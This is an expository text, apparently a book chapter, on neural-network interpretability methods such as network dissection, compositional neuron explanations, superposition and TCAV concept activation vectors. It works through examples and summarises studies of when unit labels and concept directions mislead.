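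The other reason is that class selectivity differs from concept selectivity, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge. A unit that detects beds is active in bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels, so it may match "bed" closely and still have modest class selectivity. Zhou and colleagues also found that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it reduces overall accuracy, and they regard their results as compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, likewise found that class-selective units were not critical to generalization.

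Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran a more careful version of the class-by-class test. They took a VGG-16 trained on scenes, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer, and ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt a given class. They did the ranking on training pictures and measured the effect on other pictures. These are the results for ski resorts:

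| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree. Across classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

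This is strong evidence that a class depends on a small set of units. It's weaker evidence about what those units do, because setting the snow unit to zero also removes any of its activations that the label "snow" doesn't describe. The set has about 20 units, which is fairly close to the 16 needed for an object in Net2Vec.

### Switching units off and on in an image generator

Image generators offer a more direct test, since one can see what changed in the picture. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A "tree unit" in the generator might cause trees to appear in the picture. It can't be detecting them, because it becomes active before the picture exists.

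They first matched units to concepts as in network dissection, comparing each activation map with the objects in the finished picture. The best matches were much closer than in classifiers. A unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. Then they intervened on a set of units *U*. To switch the units off, they set their activations to zero, and to switch them on, they set them to a fixed high value for the concept. The average causal effect of *U* on a concept *c* is

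δ = E[*s*c(*x*_on)] − E[*s*c(*x*_off)]

where *s*c marks the pixels that show *c*, according to a separate network that labels objects, and E is the average over pictures and positions. Trying every set of 20 among 512 units would take forever. They therefore gave each unit a dial between 0 and 1, adjusted all the dials by gradient descent to make δ large, with a penalty on large settings, and ranked the units by the result.

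In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen, but tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues guess that the generator has learned to treat some objects as optional and others as essential to the scene, which is plausible but untested. In the 2020 paper, removing the 20 units that best matched trees from a church generator cut the area of trees by 53.3%, and walls and windows that the trees had hidden appeared.

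Switching units on had less predictable effects. Activating the same 20 door units added a door of fitting size and style to a building, but almost never produced one in the sky or on a tree. Later layers evidently combine the door units' activity with the surrounding context, so these units alone do not determine whether a door appears.

In the 2018 experiments, people also looked through the images that most strongly activated each unit and, in about ten minutes, identified 20 units associated with visible defects. Switching these units off improved a standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14, where lower is better. Switching off 20 random units left it almost unchanged, at 43.17.

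These results are the best evidence for single units, because the units have predictable effects on a concept and little effect on anything else. But nearly all of the results come from sets of 20 units. Bau and colleagues report that objects tend to depend on more than one unit. In the 2020 paper's kitchen generator, a unit for windows often stayed inactive while the generator drew a large window. The experiments support describing each object as a weighted combination of a few units, with zero weight on most of the layer, which makes it much sparser than a random direction.

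### A formula instead of a word

A unit may also respond to several concepts, which makes any single word a poor label for it. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) replaced the word with a logical formula that combines concepts using AND, OR and NOT. Their search starts with the ten single concepts that have the highest IoU, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten best formulas and repeats.

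Network dissection labels unit 106 of a ResNet-18 for scenes "bullring". The ten-concept formula for this unit joins eight places with OR: bullrings, pitches, courts for tennis, badminton and volleyball, and three baseball concepts (the field, the stadium and the batter's box). It then uses AND NOT twice, to exclude football fields and railings. In other words, the unit responds to sports grounds in general, with football fields as an exception. The table shows how a formula can raise the score. The IoU values are the real ones, and I chose the pixel counts to reproduce them, for a mask of 1,000 pixels:

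| Label | Pixels the label covers | Overlap with the mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullring | 200 | 60 | 60/1,140 ≈ 0.05 |
| Best formula with 3 concepts | 900 | 200 | 200/1,700 ≈ 0.12 |
| Best formula with 10 concepts | 1,350 | 340 | 340/2,010 ≈ 0.17 |

Each OR adds a region where the unit is fairly often active, so the overlap grows faster than the union. Each NOT removes a region where the unit is mostly inactive, which shrinks the union but barely changes the overlap.

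Across all 512 units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, which is still a poor match. Some of that rise is automatic because a longer formula can always fit at least as well as a shorter one. The search may also miss the best formula, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) offers an exact method for finding it.

The formulas are more useful for seeing what kind of mixture a unit responds to. Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 random units and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination. Sometimes the dataset had no word for the common theme. For example, the unit described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responded to vertical rails. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. This classification depends on human judgement, and someone who missed the rails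 would have wrongly classed that unit as polysemantic.

Mu and Andreas also tested whether the formulas predict behaviour. In a language network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, one unit was active when the second sentence contained "nobody", and it pushed the answer towards "contradiction". When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the correct answer became "neutral", but the network answered "contradiction". The better a unit's formula fit in this network, the less accurate the network tended to be on sentences where the unit was active (a correlation of −0.60), so a unit that is easy to describe may have learned an unreliable shortcut. In the image network, the correlation was positive (0.31).

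### Three concepts in two dimensions

A network may have polysemantic units because its concepts lie along directions that don't line up with the axes, as with the lamp and bed units after a rotation of 45 degrees. Another possible reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has units, so some units must be polysemantic whichever way the axes point.

A layer with two units can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart: lamp (−1, 0), dog (0.5, 0.87) and car (0.5, −0.87). The reading for each concept is the dot product of the layer's activations with that concept's direction.

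| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Lamp reading | Dog reading | Car reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dog | 0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 is equally active on dogs and cars, so it is polysemantic. The readings are still accurate when only one concept is present, because the interference between directions is always negative and a ReLU sets it to zero. When the picture contains both a dog and a car, both readings drop to half strength, and when it contains all three concepts, the readings vanish.

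This is worthwhile when concepts rarely occur together. If each of the three concepts appears in 5% of pictures, independently of the others, only about 5% of the pictures with any concept have more than one. If each appears in half of the pictures, 57% do, and it would be better to store two concepts properly and drop the third.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks do learn such arrangements. They trained networks to compress a list of *n* numbers *x* into *m* < *n* dimensions and recover it as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*), where each column of *W* is the direction for one concept. Without the ReLU, the networks stored only the *m* most important concepts. With it, they stored more when the concepts were rare. For three equally important, equally rare concepts in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the triangle above. Five concepts formed a pentagon.

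*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that a related toy network with 1,000 concepts tended to represent more frequent concepts better, and stored most concepts either almost fully or not at all.

If real networks work like this, no set of axes gives every concept its own unit, so methods such as sparse autoencoders try to recover the larger set of directions instead. But Elhage and colleagues chose the concepts themselves and made them rare, and they say it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks. Superposition could explain the polysemantic units that Mu and Andreas counted, but so could concept directions that are merely misaligned with the axes.

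### The interpretability illusion

A unit can also seem to have one meaning when it doesn't. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed about 625,000 sentences from four datasets into BERT, a language model from 2018, and read the ten sentences that most activated each of several units in the last layer. For unit 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, and those from novels described people pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Anyone who looked at only one of these datasets would have had a clear but wrong idea of what the unit represents.

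Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for units and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Sets for random directions had patterns about as often as those for units, at 82%. On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of the activation space. The four datasets occupy separate regions, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction will therefore be neighbours that share some pattern, but the pattern changes with the dataset. The annotators probably also imagined some of the patterns, since the number each one found per direction ranged from 0.56 to 1.6.

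Some links between units and words did hold across datasets. For 915 common words, the study tested whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs within a single dataset. Only 1.9% of pairs showed the pattern in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

The finding about random directions is mostly compatible with the rotation experiment. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the vector that BERT's last layer outputs for the whole sentence. This vector is part of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its result. Elhage and colleagues list the residual stream, along with word vectors, among the places where the axes have no special status, because no non-linear function acts on each entry separately. Units there should therefore be no better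 than random directions. The warning about top examples applies much more widely, and the pool-table detector that became a horse detector under different labels is a similar case in images.

### Units in language models and vision transformers

The same distinction helps with newer networks such as transformers. Each transformer layer also contains a block, called the MLP, whose hidden units each pass through a non-linear function, so it makes sense to ask whether those units are interpretable. Elhage and colleagues write that clearly interpretable units seem to be rare in large language models, while some image networks have many. In the 2025 SemanticLens comparison, units were also less clear in vision transformers than in ResNets.

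Some researchers still explain networks one unit at a time, as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* does for image networks. Others no longer treat the single unit as special. In their 2025 framework for testing labels, Oikarinen and colleagues count any single number computed from the input as a "unit", whether it comes from one hidden variable, a linear probe, a steering vector or an entry of a sparse autoencoder, and they apply the same tests to all of them.

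I think a single unit is an easy candidate to test for a concept, and in some convolutional networks it is a good one. It still needs to be compared, as in Net2Vec, with a direction fitted to the same concept and scored on new data. In the residual stream of a language model, there is little reason to start with single units.

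## How does TCAV test whether a concept matters to a prediction?

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) checks whether a prediction is sensitive to a concept that a linear probe can detect in a layer. Kim and colleagues proposed moving a picture's activations a tiny step along the concept's direction and checking whether the score of a class, such as "zebra", goes up. In the three-unit toy layer, a tiny step along the stripes direction would raise the zebra score but not the animal score.

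### From example pictures to a derivative

For one concept, one layer and one class, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The analyst trains a linear probe on the chosen layer to separate pictures that show the concept, say striped objects, from random pictures. If the layer is convolutional, they string its maps together into one long vector.
2. They take the probe's CAV, pointing towards the concept examples, and scale it to length 1. Call this vector *v*.
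3. For each picture *x* of the class, they compute how fast the class score changes along *v*.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) point out in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the original code uses a linear support vector machine as the probe by default. This classifier finds the boundary with the widest gap on either side, so the examples closest to the boundary determine where it lies.

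For step 3, let *f*(*x*) be the layer's activations and *h* the rest of the network, which turns them into the class score (the value before the softmax). The sensitivity of the score to the concept is the directional derivative

*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the class score rises with each unit. Suppose the layer has two units, the gradient for one zebra picture is (2, −1), and the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). Then

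*S* = 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 0.4

A step of length 0.01 along the CAV would raise the zebra score by about 0.004, so the picture counts as positive. The second unit has the larger weight in the CAV and lowers the zebra score, but the first unit raises the score by more.

*S* measures the effect of a small change from the picture's current activations. For a zebra photograph, which already has plenty of stripes, it shows whether slightly more would raise the zebra score. If the network's response to stripes has levelled off, *S* can be close to zero even though the network wouldn't classify the picture as a zebra without them. Removing a concept altogether, as in the ablation experiments on units, can therefore give a different answer.

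### Counting signs

The TCAV score of a class is the share of its pictures with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of pictures in the class with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of pictures in the class)

If 80 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive *S*, the score is 0.80. It summarizes a whole class in one number, which is what Kim and colleagues had missed in saliency maps. But it ignores how large each *S* is, as two made-up concepts show:

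| Concept | *S* on 80 pictures | *S* on the other 20 | TCAV score | Average *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −0.001 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.001 | −5 | 0.80 | −1.0 |

Concept A strongly favours the class. Concept B has almost no effect on most pictures and counts strongly against the class on the rest, so its average effect is negative, yet both concepts get the same score. A score of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean that the concept accounts for 80% of the prediction, and a concept with 0.9 need not matter more than one with 0.7. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes instead, but using only the signs prevents a few extreme pictures from dominating the result.

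Near the output of many networks, the TCAV score no longer measures a share of pictures. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove this in *E-TCAV* for any layer with only a linear step between it and the class score. The class score is then *w* · *a* + *b*, where *a* is the activation vector, so the gradient is *w* for every input. The sensitivity *w* · *v* is therefore the same for every picture, and a single CAV gives a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1. This applies to the average-pooling layer of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet. A reported score of 0.7 for such a layer must come from averaging over several CAVs, so it measures how often the retrained CAV gave a positive sensitivity, not how zebras differ from one another.

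### Relative CAVs

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to have CAVs that point in similar directions because they differ from random pictures in mostly the same ways. To distinguish such concepts, the analyst can train the classifier on one concept against another, which gives a relative CAV. For example, a relative CAV for stripes would use striped pictures as the positive set and both dotted and meshed pictures as the negative set.

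Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments. A high TCAV score for "striped" then means that the zebra score rises as the activations move away from dots and mesh and towards stripes. The zebra score could rise because stripes increase it or because dots decrease it. Adding or dropping a comparison concept changes the CAV and possibly the TCAV score.

### The significance test

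A linear classifier will produce a CAV from any two sets of pictures, even two random ones. To filter out meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time. Each run gives a TCAV score for the same concept. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, which they take to mean no effect. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. Here there are two, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

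In one middle layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" got high scores for zebras, but the test removed them. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture for zebras.

The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because with 500 runs even a tiny effect becomes significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean has a standard error of about 0.0045, so a mean of 0.52 gives a *t* of about 4.5, which passes easily. The runs also share the same concept pictures, so repeating them can't reveal a badly chosen concept set. Even a set of random pictures used as a concept might pass, because whatever they happen to have in common gives all 500 CAVs a similar direction.

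A better test, described in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), is whether the concept's scores differ from those of CAVs trained on random pictures. This avoids assuming that 0.5 is the right baseline for every set of pictures.

### Zebras, aprons and dumbbells

Kim and colleagues checked that the CAVs matched the intended concepts before using them to explain predictions. They sorted new pictures by the cosine similarity between each picture's activations and a CAV. Sorting pictures of stripes by a "CEO" concept put pinstripes at the top, and sorting pictures of neckties by a "model women" concept put women wearing neckties at the top. They also altered a random image to increase its activation along a CAV, which produced recognizable patterns for knitted fabric, corgis and huskies. They judged both results by eye. The pinstripe result also shows that a CAV can pick up what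 usually accompanies a concept, in this case the suits that executives wear.

Kim and colleagues then applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Example pictures of the concepts came from labelled collections, including Broden, and from an image search engine. Many results were as expected: red mattered for predicting fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

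Other results pointed to social biases, although nobody had trained the networks to recognize gender or race. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". According to the textbook, the "East Asian" and "African" concepts were important for ping-pong balls. Earlier work had found that the ping-pong pictures were correlated with race, and TCAV quantified how the trained network responded. The effect of race grew stronger towards the output, while textures such as stripes influenced the zebra score from earlier layers on.

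For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected only 30 pictures per concept and found that "arms" mattered more than "bolo tie" or "lamp shape". This fits an earlier observation that pictures generated to excite a dumbbell unit tended to include an arm holding the weight. Thirty pictures may be enough for a contrast this clear, but treating that number as a general rule would be risky, because concept classifiers in a later test on three networks needed about 60 examples to reach consistently high accuracy.

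Findings like these are easy to over-interpret. The textbook reports that green mattered for fire engines as well as red, and takes this as evidence of a strong geographical bias towards countries with green fire engines. TCAV alone can't show whether that explanation is right, because a "green" direction could also respond to grass and trees behind the engine. The dumbbell result has stronger support because a second, independent method also supports it.

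The accuracy of the probe in step 1 roughly shows where in a network a concept becomes readable. On held-out pictures, accuracy for simple concepts such as colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for people and objects rose in later layers. This agrees with what network dissection found by counting detectors. Probe accuracy shows only whether a concept is present, not whether the network uses it, and these results lack a comparison with an untrained network.

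Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on adversarial examples, pictures altered to fool a classifier. They made the network classify near-random noise as a zebra with 100% confidence, and a slightly altered picture of something else as a zebra with 99%. In both cases, the TCAV scores for textures looked different from those for real zebras. Kim and colleagues suggest that unusual scores could help detect such pictures, but note that this may not be enough for a defence.

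### Captions written on the pictures

TCAV results that match common sense are weak evidence that the method works, because a network may not make predictions the way people expect. Kim and colleagues therefore built a case where they could estimate the right answer without using TCAV.

The TCAV paper trained four networks on captioned images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, which it also used to test saliency maps. The networks' training sets had different amounts of noise in the captions. In the first set, the caption always named the right class. In others, random words replaced a share of the captions, 30% in one example and all of them at the extreme.

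Kim et al. used accuracy on pictures without captions as an approximate ground truth, since it stays high only if a network has learned to use the image. They then trained one CAV for the image concept, using pictures of the class, and another for the caption concept, using captions whose surrounding pixels they had shuffled.

For cabs, all four networks had high accuracy without captions and high TCAV scores for the image concept. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the image concept's TCAV score increased with the noise in the captions.

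This is the paper's best evidence that TCAV measures what it should, because the accuracy figures do not depend on CAVs. But the test is small, and the cab results hardly vary, so most of the support comes from a trend across four networks in one class. Accuracy without captions also shows only whether a network can classify from the image alone. A network that relies on both the image and the caption could score well without captions and still give the caption a lot of weight when it is present.

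The 50 online workers judged saliency maps from the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Kim and colleagues report that the workers were correct 52% of the time overall, and that in more than half of the conditions they either saw no significant difference or picked the wrong concept. Whenever one kind of map led them to the right answer, the other kind did not.

The study did not test how well people interpret TCAV scores. Workers might have done much better with them, since a bar chart showing a higher score for "image" than for "caption" is hard to misread. They might also have trusted a misleading score as confidently as they trusted the saliency maps.

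### A model for eye disease

The paper's medical example is a model that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can cause blindness. The grades run from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (most severe). Doctors base the grade on specific signs, such as microaneurysms or laser treatment scars, so the task suits an explanation based on concepts. Kim and colleagues discussed the results with a medical expert.

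At level 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores and a sign with no diagnostic value had a low one. At level 1, the model was sensitive to microaneurysms, as doctors would expect, but also to a second aneurysm concept that is more typical of level 2. The model often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, which fits this finding. The expert said she would like to tell the model to give the second concept less weight at level 1.

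This case comes closer to practical use than the others because the scores provided a possible explanation for a known error. But it rests on one expert's opinion. Nobody made the correction she asked for, so the paper doesn't show whether reducing the model's sensitivity to that concept would have fixed the grades.

### Computing the CAV from averages

Training hundreds of classifiers for every concept and layer takes a long time in large networks. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 100,352 activations per picture, and some newer image networks have over a million in one layer. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, replace the classifier with two averages:

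*v* ∝ (average activation of the concept pictures) − (average activation of all pictures)

In the toy layer, the striped pictures average (2, 2, 1) and all four pictures average (1.5, 1.5, 1). The difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0), has the same direction as (1, 1, 0), the difference in means between striped and other pictures. The average of all pictures lies on the line between the two group averages, so FastCAV always has the same direction as the difference in means, the method White used for the smile vector.

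Schmalwasser and colleagues also explain when their method should agree with a support vector machine. If both groups are equally large and normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, their method gives the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical statistical classifier. A support vector machine gives the discriminant's solution for the pictures that determine its boundary, which are often most of the pictures when there are many more activations than pictures. Schmalwasser and colleagues call these assumptions strong, and real activations surely violate them, so the measured agreement matters more than this argument.

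They tested the method on eight image networks with 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones per CAV. It was 46 times faster on average. For EVA-02, one of the largest networks, a CAV took 6 seconds instead of 302. The results were similar but not identical:

| Network | Accuracy, FastCAV | Accuracy, support vector machine | Cosine similarity between the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
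| ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The averages also gave steadier directions. In ResNet-50, two FastCAV vectors for the same concept, computed with different random pictures, had an average cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.40 for vectors from the support vector machine. Part of this steadiness comes from the method itself, since the concept average stays the same and only the overall average changes. A steady direction can still be the wrong one, but it is possible to check.

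When Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated one of the 2018 analyses on GoogLeNet, both methods ranked "polka-dotted" and "striped" above "zigzagged" for ladybirds. They suspect that the stripes are blades of grass. They also used the time saved to follow texture concepts while a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, computing CAVs against 100 random sets after every pass through the training data. The CAVs' average accuracy rose during training, most sharply when the network's own accuracy jumped. This shows that training makes textures easier for CAVs to detect, which is some of the evidence missing from the 2018 layer results.

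Aslam and colleagues found that using a difference in means usually made the TCAV scores steadier too. In a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of skin lesions, the scores' average standard deviation fell from 0.27 to 0.11. But on ImageNet, scores from the support vector machine often agreed better between layers, and the team recommends keeping the support vector machine for that dataset. The difference in means is a sensible default when speed matters, but there is no general proof that it finds the better direction.

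### A softer vote

Counting signs can make the TCAV score unstable even with a better CAV. If a concept has almost no effect on the prediction for a picture, *S* is close to zero, and a slight change in the CAV can flip its sign and change whether the picture counts toward the score. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of CAVs falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random pictures, but that the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling. They recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores, as the original method does.

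In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) instead have each picture contribute Φ(α*S*) to the score, rather than 0 or 1. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The parameter α sets how steep the curve is. A very large α gives the ordinary TCAV score, and a very small one makes every picture contribute about 0.5.

They derive two choices of α. The first is 1/τ, where τ is the standard deviation of *S* for that picture across CAVs recomputed from new examples. If the errors in *S* follow a normal distribution and no value is favored in advance, the vote is then the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. The second choice, α = 1/(τ√(*s* − 1)), gives a flatter curve. It has the same expected score as averaging over *s* separate runs, with no larger variance under the same model.

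With the first choice, three pictures would vote as follows:

| *S* | Ordinary vote | Soft vote, τ = 0.4 | Soft vote, τ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| −0.04 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

The second and third pictures are nearly the same, and at τ = 0.4 they get nearly the same vote. Since this method needs only one CAV, Schnoor and colleagues advise using all examples to estimate it, the opposite of what Wenkmann and Garreau recommend. The two recommendations are compatible because averaging several runs helps with the ordinary vote, while a soft vote makes the averaging unnecessary.

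In a test on ten attributes and ten classes of birds, Schnoor and colleagues recomputed the CAVs 250 times in each setting. The second choice of α had the lowest variance and stayed close to the averaged scores. The ranking of concepts barely changed, so an analyst who only wants to know which concepts rank highest would mostly have reached the same conclusions with the old score. The test used a CAV from a larger set of pictures as its reference, so it measured agreement with a more precise CAV, not whether the concept matters to the network.

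The soft vote doesn't show how large the effect is either. The last column of the table corresponds to 100 times as many examples as the column before it, and the vote for *S* = 0.04 rises from 0.54 to 0.84 between them. With enough examples, the vote approaches 1 however small the effect, because the first choice of α measures how certain the sign is. Measuring how much a concept matters still requires looking at the values of *S* themselves.

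## When does a concept direction mislead?

A softer vote or a more precise estimate can't correct a CAV that points in the wrong direction. If the CAV points partly towards something other than the concept, TCAV attributes the influence of both to the concept. High accuracy on new pictures doesn't rule this out, because a linear classifier can separate two groups very well along a direction that isn't the concept's.

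### Why the best separator can point the wrong way

Suppose a lamp in the picture adds 1 to unit 1 and leaves unit 2 unchanged, so the direction for "lamp" is (1, 0). Brightness raises both units by the same amount, which has a variance of 1 across pictures. Each unit also has independent noise with a variance of 0.1. Lamps are equally common in bright and dark pictures.

With enough pictures, the difference in means is (1, 0), because brightness and noise average out to the same value in both groups. A classifier, however, has a reason to use unit 2. That unit contains no information about lamps, but it shows how bright the picture is, so subtracting it from unit 1 cancels most of the brightness. If the classifier's weights are (1, *w*), the gap between the two group averages is 1 for any *w*. The variance within each group is

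(1 + *w*)² + 0.1 × (1 + *w*²)

The first term comes from brightness and the second from the independent noise. The sum is smallest at *w* = −1/1.1, or about −0.91. With normally distributed noise and groups of equal size, the two directions compare as follows:

| Direction | Gap between groups | Variance within groups | Accuracy | Angle to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, (1, 0) | 1 | 1.10 | 68% | 0° |
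| Best classifier, (1, −0.91) | 1 | 0.19 | 87% | 42° |

The classifier is much better at finding lamps, but its direction is 42 degrees off, which can reverse a TCAV result. If a class score has the gradient (1, 2), adding a lamp raises the score by 1, but a step along the classifier's direction changes it by 1 − 2 × 0.91 = −0.82. The TCAV score would be 0 when it should be 1.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, worked out the general case, building on an earlier result from brain imaging. If the shared noise has variance 1 and runs along (sin τ, cos τ), and the independent noise has variance σ², the variance is smallest at

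*w* = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

This is zero only if the shared noise runs along one of the two axes. Otherwise, logistic regression and support vector machines tend to produce a tilted direction.

A second problem with classifiers is that their weights depend on the scale of each unit's activations. Multiplying a unit's activations by 10 makes the concept's effect on that unit 10 times larger, but an unpenalized logistic regression divides the unit's weight by 10. If the concept direction and the classifier weights are both (1, 1), rescaling the first unit this way changes them to (10, 1) and (0.1, 1), which are 79 degrees apart. Rescaling all units to a similar range before training helps, but Pahde and colleagues note that people often skip this step.

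To test this on real networks, the researchers needed concepts with a known direction. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin cancer dataset, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated artificial birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the beak. They paired each picture with a version that differed only in the concept, and used the difference between the two pictures' activations as the true direction. In a VGG16 network, the difference in means was closer to this direction than the support vector machine's CAV in every convolutional layer, on all three datasets. The support vector machine separated the groups better, as the derivation predicts.

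The comparison somewhat favours the difference in means, because the average difference between twins is itself a difference in means. The birds allow a more independent check. A network can classify them only by the part that defines the class, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and in EfficientNet-B0, a newer image network, the difference in means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the classifiers' CAVs gave scores closer to 0.5. In ResNet18, every method gave the right answer.

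Pahde and colleagues accept that a classifier may be better for detecting whether a concept is present. That seems right, but TCAV needs the direction in which activations move when the concept is added, and the same vector may not suit both purposes. A classifier's accuracy measures how well its direction detects the concept, not how well it matches the direction TCAV needs.

### Accurate probes that read the background

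The difference in means removes only variation that is unrelated to the concept. If pictures with lamps were also brighter by 0.5 on average, the difference would be (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0), and adding more pictures of the same kind would not correct this. White's smile vector, which also made faces more feminine, had this problem.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can perform by relying on such correlations. They used a late layer of ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden. For each object, such as a horse, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then ran it on more pictures without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as horses. They trained a second probe to separate these 50 from ordinary pictures without horses, so it never saw a horse in training.

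On new pictures, the second kind of probe detected the real concept with 74% average accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the ordinary directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that probes rely heavily on spurious correlations. Their experiment shows convincingly that high accuracy doesn't establish that a probe detects its concept, since a probe trained without examples of the concept still scored 74%. It is less clear what the ordinary probes detect. The researchers used the first probe to choose the second probe's training pictures, so the two were bound to be somewhat similar. The pictures that a horse probe wrongly labels as horses may also include cows, which share legs and fur with horses, as well as empty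 pastures.

In a second test, which addressed the background directly, the researchers cut the objects out of the test pictures and placed them on random backgrounds. They also tried CAVs trained to match the outline of the object, much as in Net2Vec, and "pooled" CAVs, which give each channel the same weight at every position.

| How the CAV was computed | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy, new backgrounds |
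|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Difference in means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| Classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Object outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% |

With new backgrounds, the ordinary classifier is barely more accurate than guessing, and the difference in means is worse. Part of the drop probably occurs because the pasted pictures look odd, which may disrupt both the network and the probe. But the CAVs trained on outlines lose much less accuracy on the same pictures, so reliance on the background must explain much of the drop. Maps of the image regions each CAV relied on support this. For "building", the classifier's CAV often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because it was detecting sky.

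More examples helped the classifiers but not the difference in means. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, the average will strongly reflect grass whatever the last picture shows, while a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit the exception. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore recommend the difference in means when examples are scarce and a classifier when they are plentiful. This is compatible with the results of Pahde and colleagues, who paired each image that had a timestamp or brightness change with an otherwise identical one, because the difference in means handles unrelated noise well but correlated concepts badly.

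An imperfect CAV can still be informative. In the same ResNet-50, a step along the CAV for "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, whichever method produced the CAV, compared with close to 50% for most other classes. In several late layers, however, the scores of dog breeds rose about as often as those of other classes, even though probes on late layers are usually accurate.

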